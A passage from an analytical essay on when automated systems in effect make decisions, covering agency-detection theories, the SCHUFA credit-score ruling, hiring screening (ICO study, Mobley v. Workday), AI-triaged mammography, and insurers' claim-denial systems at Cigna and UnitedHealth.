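The theorem does not refute their calculation, which compares how well the descriptions on a limited list predict behaviour rather than testing whether some goal fits. But it does show that the result depends heavily on the list. For example, in another path from the maze, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned towards the green one. For these same movements, the device description is favoured by about a trillion to one if agents must keep the same goal throughout, but the agent description is favoured by hundreds of trillions to one if agents may occasionally change goals.

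Listing every possible device program doesn't help either, because some of those programs work out how to reach a goal and then pursue it. As Orseau and colleagues acknowledge, the advantage of calling something an agent could then never grow beyond a fixed limit. They suggest giving less weight to programs that take long to run, which is another choice someone has to make.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test depends on a different choice: which variables to put in the graph. They add that if the real decision is missing from the graph, the procedure labels that decision's effects as decisions. For example, a manager might raise the pass mark whenever too many people apply for a job. If the graph leaves out the pass mark, the software's rejections could appear to be the decision.

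Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this holds for agency in general. In their view, whether a system is an agent always depends on where one draws its boundary, which causes one considers, which goals count as meaningful and which changes count as adapting. The live-traffic planner illustrates the last choice, because its output changes with the traffic but is always the same for the same traffic. They offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and leave open how to choose among the possible frames.

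Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. They propose a measurable condition that any agent must meet, which is that the system's own activity changes the rules by which it processes information. Thermostats and decision trees don't meet it. Applying the condition to the recommender still runs into the boundary problem, because someone has to decide whether the nightly retraining is part of the system.

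Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define an agent as a system together with a chosen interpretation, which has to stay consistent as new information arrives. This requirement rules out some interpretations but does not select a single one. McGregor and colleagues also have no way yet to rank the interpretations they permit, though they suspect that limits on memory and computation will provide one.

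Dennett's reply about the lectern still seems the best available. He prefers the reading that predicts something people didn't already know. This works well for stones and chess programs, but it helps much less when a company and its critics disagree about a borderline product, because each side can pick the frame that suits it.

### Deciding without being an agent

A simple scoring formula is clearly a device. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 700 points, deducts 60 for each missed payment, adds 5 for each year in the current job, and refuses anyone who scores below 620. An applicant with two missed payments and four years in her job scores 700 − 120 + 20 = 600, so the lender refuses her.

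On the first test, the formula is a device. The rule predicts every score exactly, while "it wants to avoid bad debts" predicts them less accurately. For example, a system with that goal might disregard two payments that went missing through the bank's own error, but the formula deducts 120 points anyway. The formula is also a device on the second test, because it would still deduct 60 points for each missed payment even if people with missed payments began to repay more reliably than everyone else. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which builds on Kenton and colleagues, requires an agent to represent how actions lead to outcomes, which the formula does not do.

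None of this helps the applicant. If a loan officer formally decides but signs whatever the screen shows, the formula has in practice made the decision to refuse the loan. Credit scores in Germany have raised the same problem. A formula that fails the second test may even be worse for applicants, because it will keep producing refusals after the reason for them has disappeared.

A larger scoring model might pass the first test, as AlphaGo's network does, if "it is trying to predict who will repay" is a much simpler description than a list of its millions of weights. Passing the test would leave the refused applicant no better or worse off. The triangle heading for the magenta balloon is almost certainly an agent by the first test, but it makes no decisions for anyone. The retrained recommender is an agent by the second test, but if an editor reads all the candidate posts and chooses which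 to publish, the editor decides what readers see.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) objects to saying that AI "decides", arguing that the word implies agency, which requires intentions of one's own, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility, whereas AI systems get their purposes from outside. That may be a fair account of human decisions. But the loan officer who signs without reading has intentions, consciousness and responsibility, and still didn't choose between lending to this applicant and refusing her. It is useful to have a word for what the formula did, even if the formula has no mind.

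*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a demanding minimum for agents, including standing intent and the ability to revise behaviour after feedback. It accepts that a system below this minimum can still hold delegated authority, and calls it a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent. A lender could therefore prove that its formula is not an agent without giving any evidence that the loan officer makes the decisions.

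## Credit scores and job screening

A German bank can buy credit scores from SCHUFA, a private credit agency, instead of calculating its own, but SCHUFA doesn't decide who gets a loan. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on whether SCHUFA was making decisions about people or only supplying banks with information.

### The score and the loan

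SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to do something in future, such as repay a loan. It assumes that a person will behave as others with similar characteristics did. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerns a woman identified as OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which facts it had used and how it weighted them, saying that these were trade secrets. It added that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions about contracts themselves.

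OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. It expressly includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether she is reliable. The CJEU treats the right as a ban, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. A company may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if she has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on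 a contract or consent, she can at least ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the result.

Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply to SCHUFA if only the bank made a decision. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and the court found the word broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. As for the effect on the applicant, the Wiesbaden court had found that the bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

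Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. The first refuses everybody below 90%. At the second, a loan officer goes through payslips and debts and lends to half of the people below 90%. By that reasoning, SCHUFA has made a decision about the first bank's applicant but probably not about the second's, although it did the same thing for both. This is odd, and awkward for SCHUFA, which may not know how each bank uses its scores. But it makes sense if the question is who selects, because that depends on what happens at the bank.

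By the definition used here, the score and the 90% cut-off together made a de facto decision at the first bank, though the letter carried the bank's name. The person at the bank who chose the cut-off could also be said to have decided. But like the people who set the weights of a suitability score, that person didn't know which applicants would fall below the cut-off, and it turned applicants down only in combination with a formula the bank had never seen.

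### The gap in protection

The CJEU also had a practical reason for its reading. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If calculating the score only prepared for the bank's decision, OQ could not demand this from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank might have to give her the information, but it generally doesn't have it.

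This is a good reason to make SCHUFA explain the score, since nobody else can, but it doesn't show who chose to refuse the loan. It also applies to more cases than the ruling does. The customer of the second bank has just as much trouble finding out why her score is low, and the score may well have hurt her. But her loan officer weighs it against other things, so the bank may not draw on it strongly enough to entitle her to an explanation from SCHUFA under the ruling.

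In February 2025, the same court clarified what the explanation must contain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied, in a form an ordinary person can follow, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

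Under the 2023 judgment, SCHUFA's scores were lawful only if they fell under one of the exceptions in Article 22. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law provided one. The only candidate was Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court already had serious doubts about it, partly because it regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them. If the paragraph were incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would not only lack a legal basis but also be breaking the ban in Article 22.

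### Proving that a lender "draws strongly" on a score

Verfassungsblog (2023), a German blog on constitutional law, points out that the whole ruling depends on a factual finding. The CJEU took the phrase "in almost all cases" from the Wiesbaden court and did not test it. An applicant refused by another lender may have to prove the point again with only her own refusal as evidence, while the bank holds the figures.

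Even if the bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with a low score, it may not be following the score. People with low scores often have low incomes and large debts too, and the bank's staff might have refused 90 of the 100 after looking at their payslips alone. A better test is to compare applicants with similar incomes and debts whose scores fall just above and just below the cut-off. If the bank refuses 20 of 100 people just above it and 95 of 100 just below it, the score accounts for most of the difference, because little else separates the two groups. If it refuses 90 above and 95 below, the score has little effect.

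The bank would have to run this test or give somebody else the data, and it has little reason to do either voluntarily. The test also doesn't establish where "strongly" begins. The CJEU gave no percentage, though it also spoke of the score playing "a determining role". A result of 20 refusals above the cut-off and 95 below seems clear enough, but two courts could easily disagree about 40 and 65.

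A lender could also try to escape the ruling by having an employee sign off on each refusal. If the sign-offs changed no decisions, the gap between the two groups would stay as wide as before, and the comparison would show this fairly quickly.

### Applicants the recruiter never sees

A loan officer who follows the score can still read the application, but in recruitment the person who is supposed to decide may never see it. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns that an employer may reject an application with a score below a set threshold "before a human recruiter can review it". The software then decides by omission, settling the applicant's case by keeping the application from the recruiter.

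In another version of the example, the software passes on to the recruiter only the 40 of 400 applicants it marks as suitable. She reads all 40 applications, finds that 12 of the applicants aren't suitable, and picks her eight interviewees from the other 28. Her override rate is 30%, which is high, and she is plainly reading the applications and thinking for herself.

Now suppose that two firms get exactly these results, and that somebody later reads the 360 rejected applications at each of them.

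| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the software passes on | 40 | 40 |
| Applicants the recruiter then finds unsuitable | 12 | 12 |
| Her override rate | 30% | 30% |
| Suitable applicants among the 360 rejected | 4 | 24 |
| Share of all suitable applicants that the software removed | 4 of 32 (12.5%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

Firm B's software rejects nearly half of the suitable applicants, but its recruiter's override rate is the same as at Firm A. Counting all 400 outputs doesn't reveal the difference either, because the rate is then 3% at both firms. The recruiter can correct the software only when it lets an unsuitable applicant through. She won't hear about the suitable applicants it rejects, because a good applicant who gets a rejection email usually applies somewhere else.

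The firm could find out by sampling. It would draw, say, 60 of the 360 rejected applications at random, mix them with some from the shortlist, and ask the recruiter to judge them all with the scores hidden, since she might otherwise go along with them. If she finds four suitable people among the 60, the best estimate for the whole 360 is 24, though with such a small sample the true number could easily be anywhere from about 10 to 55. She would have to read 60 more applications, when the point of the software was to read fewer, but a firm that hires all year round could do this occasionally rather than for every job.

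Recruiters have always left applications unread. Without software, a recruiter with 400 applications might have read the first 40 to arrive and discarded the rest. A decent filter probably selects better than order of arrival, which is a good reason to buy one. But the recruiter who uses it still doesn't decide to reject the other 360 applicants, just as she wouldn't have if she had read only the first 40 applications to arrive.

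Another objection is that many systems only rank people, so the recruiter could still scroll down and open number 41. That is true, and the Jobindex figures suggest that some recruiters do look well beyond the list that software gives them. This is easy to check, because the system can log which applications anyone opens. If nobody ever goes past number 40, the ranking works as a filter that determines which applicants the recruiter reads about, even though the recruiter chose how many.

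### The British study of employers

The ICO found this pattern in real hiring when it studied more than 30 employers, most of whom thought their software only supported decisions. In its 31 March statement, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO calls on businesses to review how they use automated decisions in recruitment.

The employers mostly used the software for jobs that attract many applicants, and for graduates and school-leavers with little on their CVs yet. They used it before candidates had any direct contact with a person. Some tools scored CVs and written answers. Others scored games and psychometric tests, or assessed the language and tone of video interviews to predict personality. Some employers the ICO approached had stopped using automated recruitment because they no longer needed it.

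Most employers told the ICO that a manager looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and chose candidates manually. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-ranked candidates. Employers also couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO saw the conflict between saving time and involving a person most clearly in rejections. Most applicants are rejected, so most of the time saved comes from not reading their applications.

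Employers who mistakenly thought they weren't automating decisions had not set up the safeguards the law requires for automated ones, and their privacy notices did not fully tell candidates what was happening. Many did have an ordinary procedure for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considered a good starting point. Only a few regularly checked their results for bias.

The study provides less evidence about how good the decisions were. The ICO looked at how employers organised their hiring, not at who got the jobs, so it has no count of suitable people rejected and would not have distinguished Firm A from Firm B. It also named no employer or product.

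The ICO did give an example of meaningful human involvement, the test in UK law. A recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, along with other material such as CVs, and then decides whether each of them progresses. At five minutes each, 10,000 applications would take one person over 800 hours. The ICO lets employers either do this for every candidate or acknowledge that the decision is automated and apply the safeguards that follow. For very large intakes the second option seems more realistic, and it is certainly better than having a manager approve 9,000 rejections without considering them so that the firm can claim a human made the decisions.

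In an earlier report on the developers of these tools, the ICO had noted that many did not design or market their products to make decisions. The developer can therefore say that the employer decides, and the employer can say that its managers decide, but the managers may be following the score.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American court has been considering that chain of statements since February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and been rejected every time. One was for a job at Hewlett Packard Enterprise that he says matched the one he was already doing there as a contractor.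 Another time he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

Mobley's case is mainly about disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. He claims that Workday's screening tools do this to applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024) let that claim go ahead. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley gave no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order does not establish what the software did.

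Lin gave weight to the number of rejections, comparing them to 100 qualified applicants like Mobley all failing at one employer. That comparison may be too generous to Mobley, because anything in his CV that puts employers off would count against him every time. Mobley's side has estimated that employers using Workday received 266 million applications in 2023 and made 24 million offers, or about one offer for every 11 applications. If each of his applications had that chance independently, 100 failures in a row would happen only about once in 13,000 tries. But somebody with a 2% chance each time would fail 100 times in a row about 13% of the time. His record justifies examining the software, but it can't show by itself that the software caused the rejections.

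### The vendor as the employers' agent

The federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers, and Workday wasn't going to employ Mobley. But the laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was an agent of the companies that used its software. He also argued that Workday was an employment agency. Lin rejected that argument because employment agencies find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself.

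Lin accepted the agent theory for the time being. She read these laws as treating a company as an agent if employers have handed it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. As a counterexample, her order describes an employer who sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40. The maker of the spreadsheet is not an agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Neither is the email provider that delivers the rejections. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools recommend some candidates and reject others, and do more than apply the employer's criteria "in a rote way".

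This is close to the ICO's distinction between a yes/no question about the right to work and a suitability score. In the spreadsheet example, a person picked the rule and knew exactly whom it would exclude. Lin also relied on a different argument. She asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who went to a historically Black college and sells it to employers who don't know what it does. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination, so it seems nobody would be liable unless the vendor were liable as an agent.

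Like the CJEU's concern about OQ, this argument is about who should answer for the result. It would be a strong argument for suing that vendor even if nobody could agree whether the vendor, the tool or the employer had made the decision. The spreadsheet example is a better guide to who selects the applicants.

The legal agent here is Workday the company, not its software. The theory also fits ordinary agency law rather loosely. In the *Restatement*, an agent acts under the principal's control, but Lin treated Workday as separately liable partly because nobody had alleged that its customers controlled it tightly. She looked at which function the employers had handed over, and it made no difference to her whether a person or a program carried it out.

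### Workday's answer

Workday says its customers make the decisions. In a 2025 brief, it compares its recruiting product to Microsoft Word, which people buy off the shelf and use as they like. Customers choose what to ask applicants and which features to switch on, and they can ignore any AI output. They can also review every application individually. Some do, while others sort applicants into groups and send mass rejections. Workday denies that its software recommends or screens candidates.

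Some of Workday's response is a good answer to Mobley. Workday explains that customers can set the software to reject anyone who gives a particular answer, for example that they won't relocate. Such a rule would also send out rejections in the middle of the night. The 1:50 a.m. rejection therefore suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show whether a fixed rule or an AI score rejected it. Workday also reports that when its lawyers questioned Mobley under oath, he could document or remember only 20 of the jobs he had applied for, and that the first four people to join him admitted they weren't qualified for some of theirs.

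The rest is weaker. An application can be available for review without anyone reviewing it, and the 360 in the recruiter's database are available too. The comparison with Word works for the rule about relocating, where the customer has made the choice and the software carries it out, but not for a feature that measures how well a CV matches a job, since Word doesn't assess which letters deserve an answer.

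In May 2025 Lin allowed people over 40 to join the age claim together, as a "collective". The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) found that they had a common complaint about Workday's use of an AI system to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that this was a preliminary step with a "low bar", and Workday could challenge it later.

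For the CJEU, the outcome depended on how strongly the bank drew on the score. Lin reasoned differently. MLex's *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status* (2025) quotes her as finding that the question of age bias "cuts across the proposed collective", whatever weight particular employers give the software. This fits her view of the injury, which according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) was losing the right "to compete on equal footing with other candidates". On that view, an applicant whom the software unfairly ranks 200th has a complaint even if a human reads all 400 applications and makes the final choice. Workday could therefore lose the case without anyone showing that its software makes the hiring decisions.

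Workday's evidence is that its customers *received* more than 1.1 billion applications between 2020 and 2024. Law and the Workplace reports Workday as saying that 1.1 billion applications "were rejected" using its software, but in the brief Workday offers that figure as what Mobley's allegations would imply. Neither figure is a count of the people an AI feature turned down.

### The position in late 2026

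In June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's employment law proceed because Workday is headquartered in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, many of the plaintiffs live and applied for jobs outside California, but they allege that Workday developed and ran the screening there. The court also held that an employer's agent can be directly liable under that law for its own discrimination, even where the employer would not be.

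*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, reported that by September the plaintiffs were asking to sue on behalf of much larger groups. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the great majority of the 15,000.

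The plaintiffs are challenging three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. The plaintiffs' statements cover 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday argues that the plaintiffs describe rejection or silence from both groups of employers.

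This is not strong evidence that the features make no difference, because people join a lawsuit about rejections after employers reject them, so their stories would end the same way whatever the software did. Testing for a difference would require comparing how often each kind of employer rejects applicants over 40 and under 40. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also argues that the data obtained in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and would not give an opinion on causes. If Workday is right, the plaintiffs have a serious problem, because they have to prove the disparity. But the lack of proof would be weak evidence that the software is fair.

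Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or that Workday was in fact the employers' agent.

Workday also argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so whether it acted as an agent must be settled separately for each job. It is largely true that who decides has to be established job by job, because one recruiter may ignore the match score while another never opens an application that scores badly, even if both use the same feature. But the same applies to Workday's claim that recruiters decide. Nobody can confirm it without looking at each job, and more than 11,500 organisations use the software.

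## Triage of mammograms and insurance claims

Triage means sorting cases by urgency, risk or promise so that some get more human attention than others. Breast screening is an unusually good place to test it, because a programme that misses a cancer often finds out when the woman develops symptoms and a doctor diagnoses her. An employer that rejects a good applicant unread will probably never find out. American health insurers also sort cases with software and say that a medical professional makes the decision, but much less is known about their mistakes.

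### One radiologist or two

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In a trial that began in April 2021, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening in which AI software sorted the examinations first. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

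The software gives each examination a risk score and helps radiologists spot suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a rule under which one radiologist reads the images if the score is low or intermediate, and two read them if it is high. The radiologists then decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The software can't make that decision or clear her before a radiologist has read the images.

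*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. Double reading takes 200 readings per 100 examinations. Reading 90 of them once and 10 twice takes 110, or 45% fewer. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found a 44.3% cut in reading workload, so practically all of the saving came from dropping second readings.

Radiologists in the AI group still found more cancers. In the interim analysis, they found 6.1 per 1,000 women, against 5.1 in the other group. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For the whole trial, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives 6.4 against 5.0, which is clearly significant. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so false alarms were no more common in the AI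 group.

### The cancers that screening missed

The trial's main purpose was to compare rates of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, which is 12% fewer. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't show that the software reduces interval cancers. The researchers narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as they had set out to do. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also treats the 12% drop as not statistically significant.

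The better-known result is for sensitivity, the share of all the cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Finding extra cancers raises sensitivity even if just as many are missed. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the sizes of the two groups as 53,043 and 52,872 women, so the rates work out to about 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 264 without, and about 82 and 93 interval cancers. Radiologists in the AI group therefore found some 75 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up afterwards. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 79%.

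Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced only years later, or never have caused harm. The European panel thinks finding them was a benefit, because most were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel is probably right. Later screening rounds would be a good test, since fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group if radiologists caught them earlier.

### Who chose the single reading

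Suppose the software gives a woman's examination a low score, the one radiologist who reads it sees nothing suspicious, and she gets a letter giving her the all-clear. The radiologist decided not to recall her, but didn't decide that nobody else would look. The people who set up the trial chose the rule without knowing which women it would affect, and the software selected her. That selection was a decision, because it deprived her of a second look that might have caught something. It was a mild case of deciding by omission, since one radiologist still saw all her images.

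*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* allows a rough estimate of how many cancers a screening programme would miss if examinations with lower AI scores got only one reading. An AI system scored 13,896 past examinations from 1 to 10. Of these, 1,254 had cancer, a far higher share than in normal screening, and about 80% of the cancers got a 10. Radiologists had originally found 949 of the cancers at screening. Of those, 69 scored below 10, and in 21 of the 69 only one of the two radiologists had flagged the images. If a programme gave second readings only to examinations scoring 10, and just one of the two radiologists, chosen at random, read each of those 21, it would miss about half of them. This would be 10 or 11 of the 949 cancers, or roughly 1%.

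The software's help in finding cancers can more than make up for such a loss. In Korea's screening programme, only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so the software has no second reading to remove. Radiologists in a study of that programme found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the software's help and 5.01 without it, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The Swedish trial tested triage and detection help together, so its results don't show the effect of either alone, and a hospital that bought only the triage couldn't cite the 80.5%.

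Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tried a design in which the software can only add human review. Two radiologists read every examination without seeing the software's result. If the software's score is above a set level, the examination goes to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist flagged it. This found more cancers than ordinary double reading, but it keeps both human readings, so it doesn't provide the time savings that make triage attractive.

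Automation bias is an obvious worry, because the single reader might look less carefully at an examination that the software rates as low-risk. The trial can't show how often this happened, but its results already include any harm the bias did, because it measured what radiologists found in a real screening programme.

### Cigna's list

Cigna, a large American health insurer, has used a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") for over a decade. Cigna's staff listed the tests and treatments that are acceptable for each diagnosis. If the codes on a claim match the list, the system approves payment. If they don't, it sends the claim to a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial.

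Most of what outsiders know about these signatures comes from ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), which draws on internal documents and former employees. The employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of the doctors said. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim.

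Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, but doesn't give its own figure. It says its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" before they approve a denial. It also says PxDx speeds up payment, and it told ProPublica that nobody loses care because the review happens after treatment. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary.

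Even if Cigna is right about what its doctors look at, they mostly see the same codes and policy that the system has compared. A doctor could catch an error in the matching, but without the medical file she couldn't tell much about an unusual patient, however long she took.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. About seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

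The doctor who signed his first letter probably didn't make that decision, but that doesn't mean the software did. PxDx resembles the job-application filter that rejects anyone without the right to work in the UK, in that people wrote the list and knew which combinations it would refuse. In 2014, before Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list, its officials estimated that doing so would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. For Cigna as a company, PxDx is a tool that carries out its choices. But the claim that a doctor decides each case seems false. In the letter, Cigna tells one patient that he didn't need a test, but the list can establish only that people with his diagnosis don't usually need it.

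In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the lawsuit go ahead because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and only two named plaintiffs remained. In the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class, with Cigna's reply due in January 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

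### nH Predict and the date of the review

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group concerns people in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million earlier patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, as Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

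The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different process. About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, review whether patients' stays are still necessary. A coordinator can approve more coverage but can't deny it. If she can't establish that a stay is still necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 doctors, who applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Becker’s *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's services business, who called the tool "a guide" to the help a patient may need.

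If that account is accurate, patients have considerable protection, because neither the software nor most of the staff can deny coverage. But the memorandum also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a stay, though they have the final say on the schedule. Suppose two patients will both need 30 days, and the program predicts 16 for one and 28 for the other. If the coordinator follows the predictions, the first patient faces a review 12 days earlier, and coverage may end at any review. That would be triage, because staff would give extra attention to patients whose care seems like it should be over.

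According to Potter, internal documents show that in 2023 naviHealth aimed to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, coordinators had almost no room for judgement. If it applied to the average, they could offset a long stay with a short one, but they would still have a reason to cut somebody's stay short.

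The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to disclose records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators, which should help settle this. The company must also hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, but it doesn't have to disclose the source code. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This suggests that the software contributed to the increase, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone. The increase also doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

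Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the original claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining case is mainly a contract dispute over whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents, which state that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), filed in August, the plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid because they didn't get the promised review. On that theory, even a patient whose denial was medically correct may have overpaid. The court has not yet ruled on whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Under the timetable in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

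### What successful appeals can't measure

People who post about the UnitedHealth case often say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter traces this figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the overall error rate depends almost entirely on the 9,980 denials that nobody appealed.

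| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials out of 10,000 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 2,014 | 20% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 90% |

The appeal figures are the same in every row. The true rate is probably below 90%, because people with a strong case and a doctor willing to support them are more likely to appeal. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can, so a low appeal rate isn't evidence that the denials were right.

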